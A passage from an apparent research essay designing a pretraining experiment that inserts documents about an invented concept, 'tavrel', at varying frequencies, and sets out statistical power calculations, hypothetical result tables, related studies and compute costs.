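Inserting an invented concept gives the most control, because the researcher knows exactly how many documents mention it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted descriptions of fictional entities and tested memorisation separately from generalisation. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts at different rates. Accuracy was around chance with no insertions and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of insertions, which is a reason to space the frequencies by factors of 100.

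Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences containing invented words into a small corpus between 0 and 100 times. Models learned from sentences identical to the correct test sentences, but they failed to learn three of the seven grammatical patterns when the inserted sentences had the same structure with different vocabulary.

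In the same study, scores on three tasks were 81–91% with no inserted sentences when the invented words had ordinary spelling, probably because a plural "s" gave the answer away. Scores were 47–62% when each invented word was a single new token without such endings.

We can test the relocation claim with the earlier example of a promise that someone can keep only by breaking another. We call this concept a "tavrel" and add the word to the model's vocabulary as one token. Half of the documents describe the concept in general terms without judging any case. The other half apply it: "Lena had told her boss she would stay until seven, so her promise to meet her brother at six was a tavrel." The experiment has four steps.

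1. The researcher generates 1,000,000 documents about tavrels, and as many similar documents about promises that never use the word.
2. Four models start from the same weights and train on corpora that contain 0, 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 tavrel documents. The similar documents fill the remaining places, so every corpus has the same size. At 700 tokens each, a million documents would make up about 0.13% of a 550-billion-token corpus.
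3. Each model receives 2,000 unlabelled stories and a prompt that asks whether the promise in each is a tavrel, without defining the word. The researcher runs a label-free method on one copy of the model and fine-tunes another on correct labels.
4. Both copies judge 1,000 new stories, half of which contain a tavrel. Half of each group end with someone angry, so a method that sorts stories by anger scores 50%.

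The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items and an accuracy near 50%, it is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is √2 times as large, or 2.2 points, so a 5-point difference is about 2.2 standard errors.

This calculation accounts only for variation due to the choice of test items. Training the same model again from different random initial weights would also change its score. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × (1.58² + 3²)) = 4.8 points, and a 5-point difference could easily arise by chance. The researcher therefore needs several training runs per frequency.

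The table shows some possible results, with accuracies in per cent for 0, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 documents.

| Label-free | Labelled | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 51, 72, 88 | 55, 60, 85, 90 | The documents supply the concept, and the method finds it once there are enough of them |
| 50, 50, 51, 53 | 55, 60, 85, 90 | The model learns the concept, but the method does not find it |
| 50, 50, 50, 51 | 55, 55, 56, 56 | The model does not learn the concept |
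| 50, 51, 72, 88 | 90, 90, 91, 91 | The labels alone teach the concept, so the control needs fewer labels |
| 80, 80, 82, 85 | 90, 90, 91, 91 | The word or the stories contain a clue |

A high label-free score with no tavrel documents would suggest a flaw in the experiment, because the model would have had no information about what the word means.

The first pattern would support the idea that pretraining supplies the supervision. It would not show whether the descriptions or the applications mattered, because their numbers rise together. Two more models can separate their effects, one with 10,000 descriptions and no applications, and one with 10,000 applications and no descriptions.

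Testing the human-data version requires another variation, because the stories are human text or come from models trained on it. A program could instead generate schedules of numbered tasks and deadlines, with a symbol beside any task that can be completed only by missing another deadline. A model trained only on these schedules would have to recognise such tasks in new schedules. The table gives illustrative accuracies that would support or refute each version.

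| Version | Supporting pattern | Refuting pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Without labels, a network with random weights scores 50% and a pretrained one 72% | The network with random weights also scores 72% |
| Human-data | The model trained on schedules scores 85% with labels and 50% without | It scores 72% without labels |
| Applied-concept | Without labels, the model trained on descriptions scores 50% and the one trained on applications 72% | The model trained on descriptions also scores 72% |

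If the model trained on schedules failed even with labels, the result would be inconclusive, because the schedules might have been too poor to teach the concept. A defender of the applied-concept version could also dispute the pattern of results meant to refute it, because people have applied "promise" and "break" many times. That is true, but the defender would be conceding that a model can combine familiar concepts into one that nobody had applied for it.

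Results can also depend on which checkpoint is tested. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true. The final checkpoint could be in either state, so experiments should test several late checkpoints from each run.

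The main barrier is compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so training six models of that size three times each would take about 360,000 hours. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses less compute by running many insertion experiments within a single pretraining run. A researcher could insert twenty invented concepts, five at each frequency, and compare them within one model. Using many concepts would also reduce the risk that the result depends on something peculiar to promises, though the researcher would have to check that the concepts did not interfere with one another.
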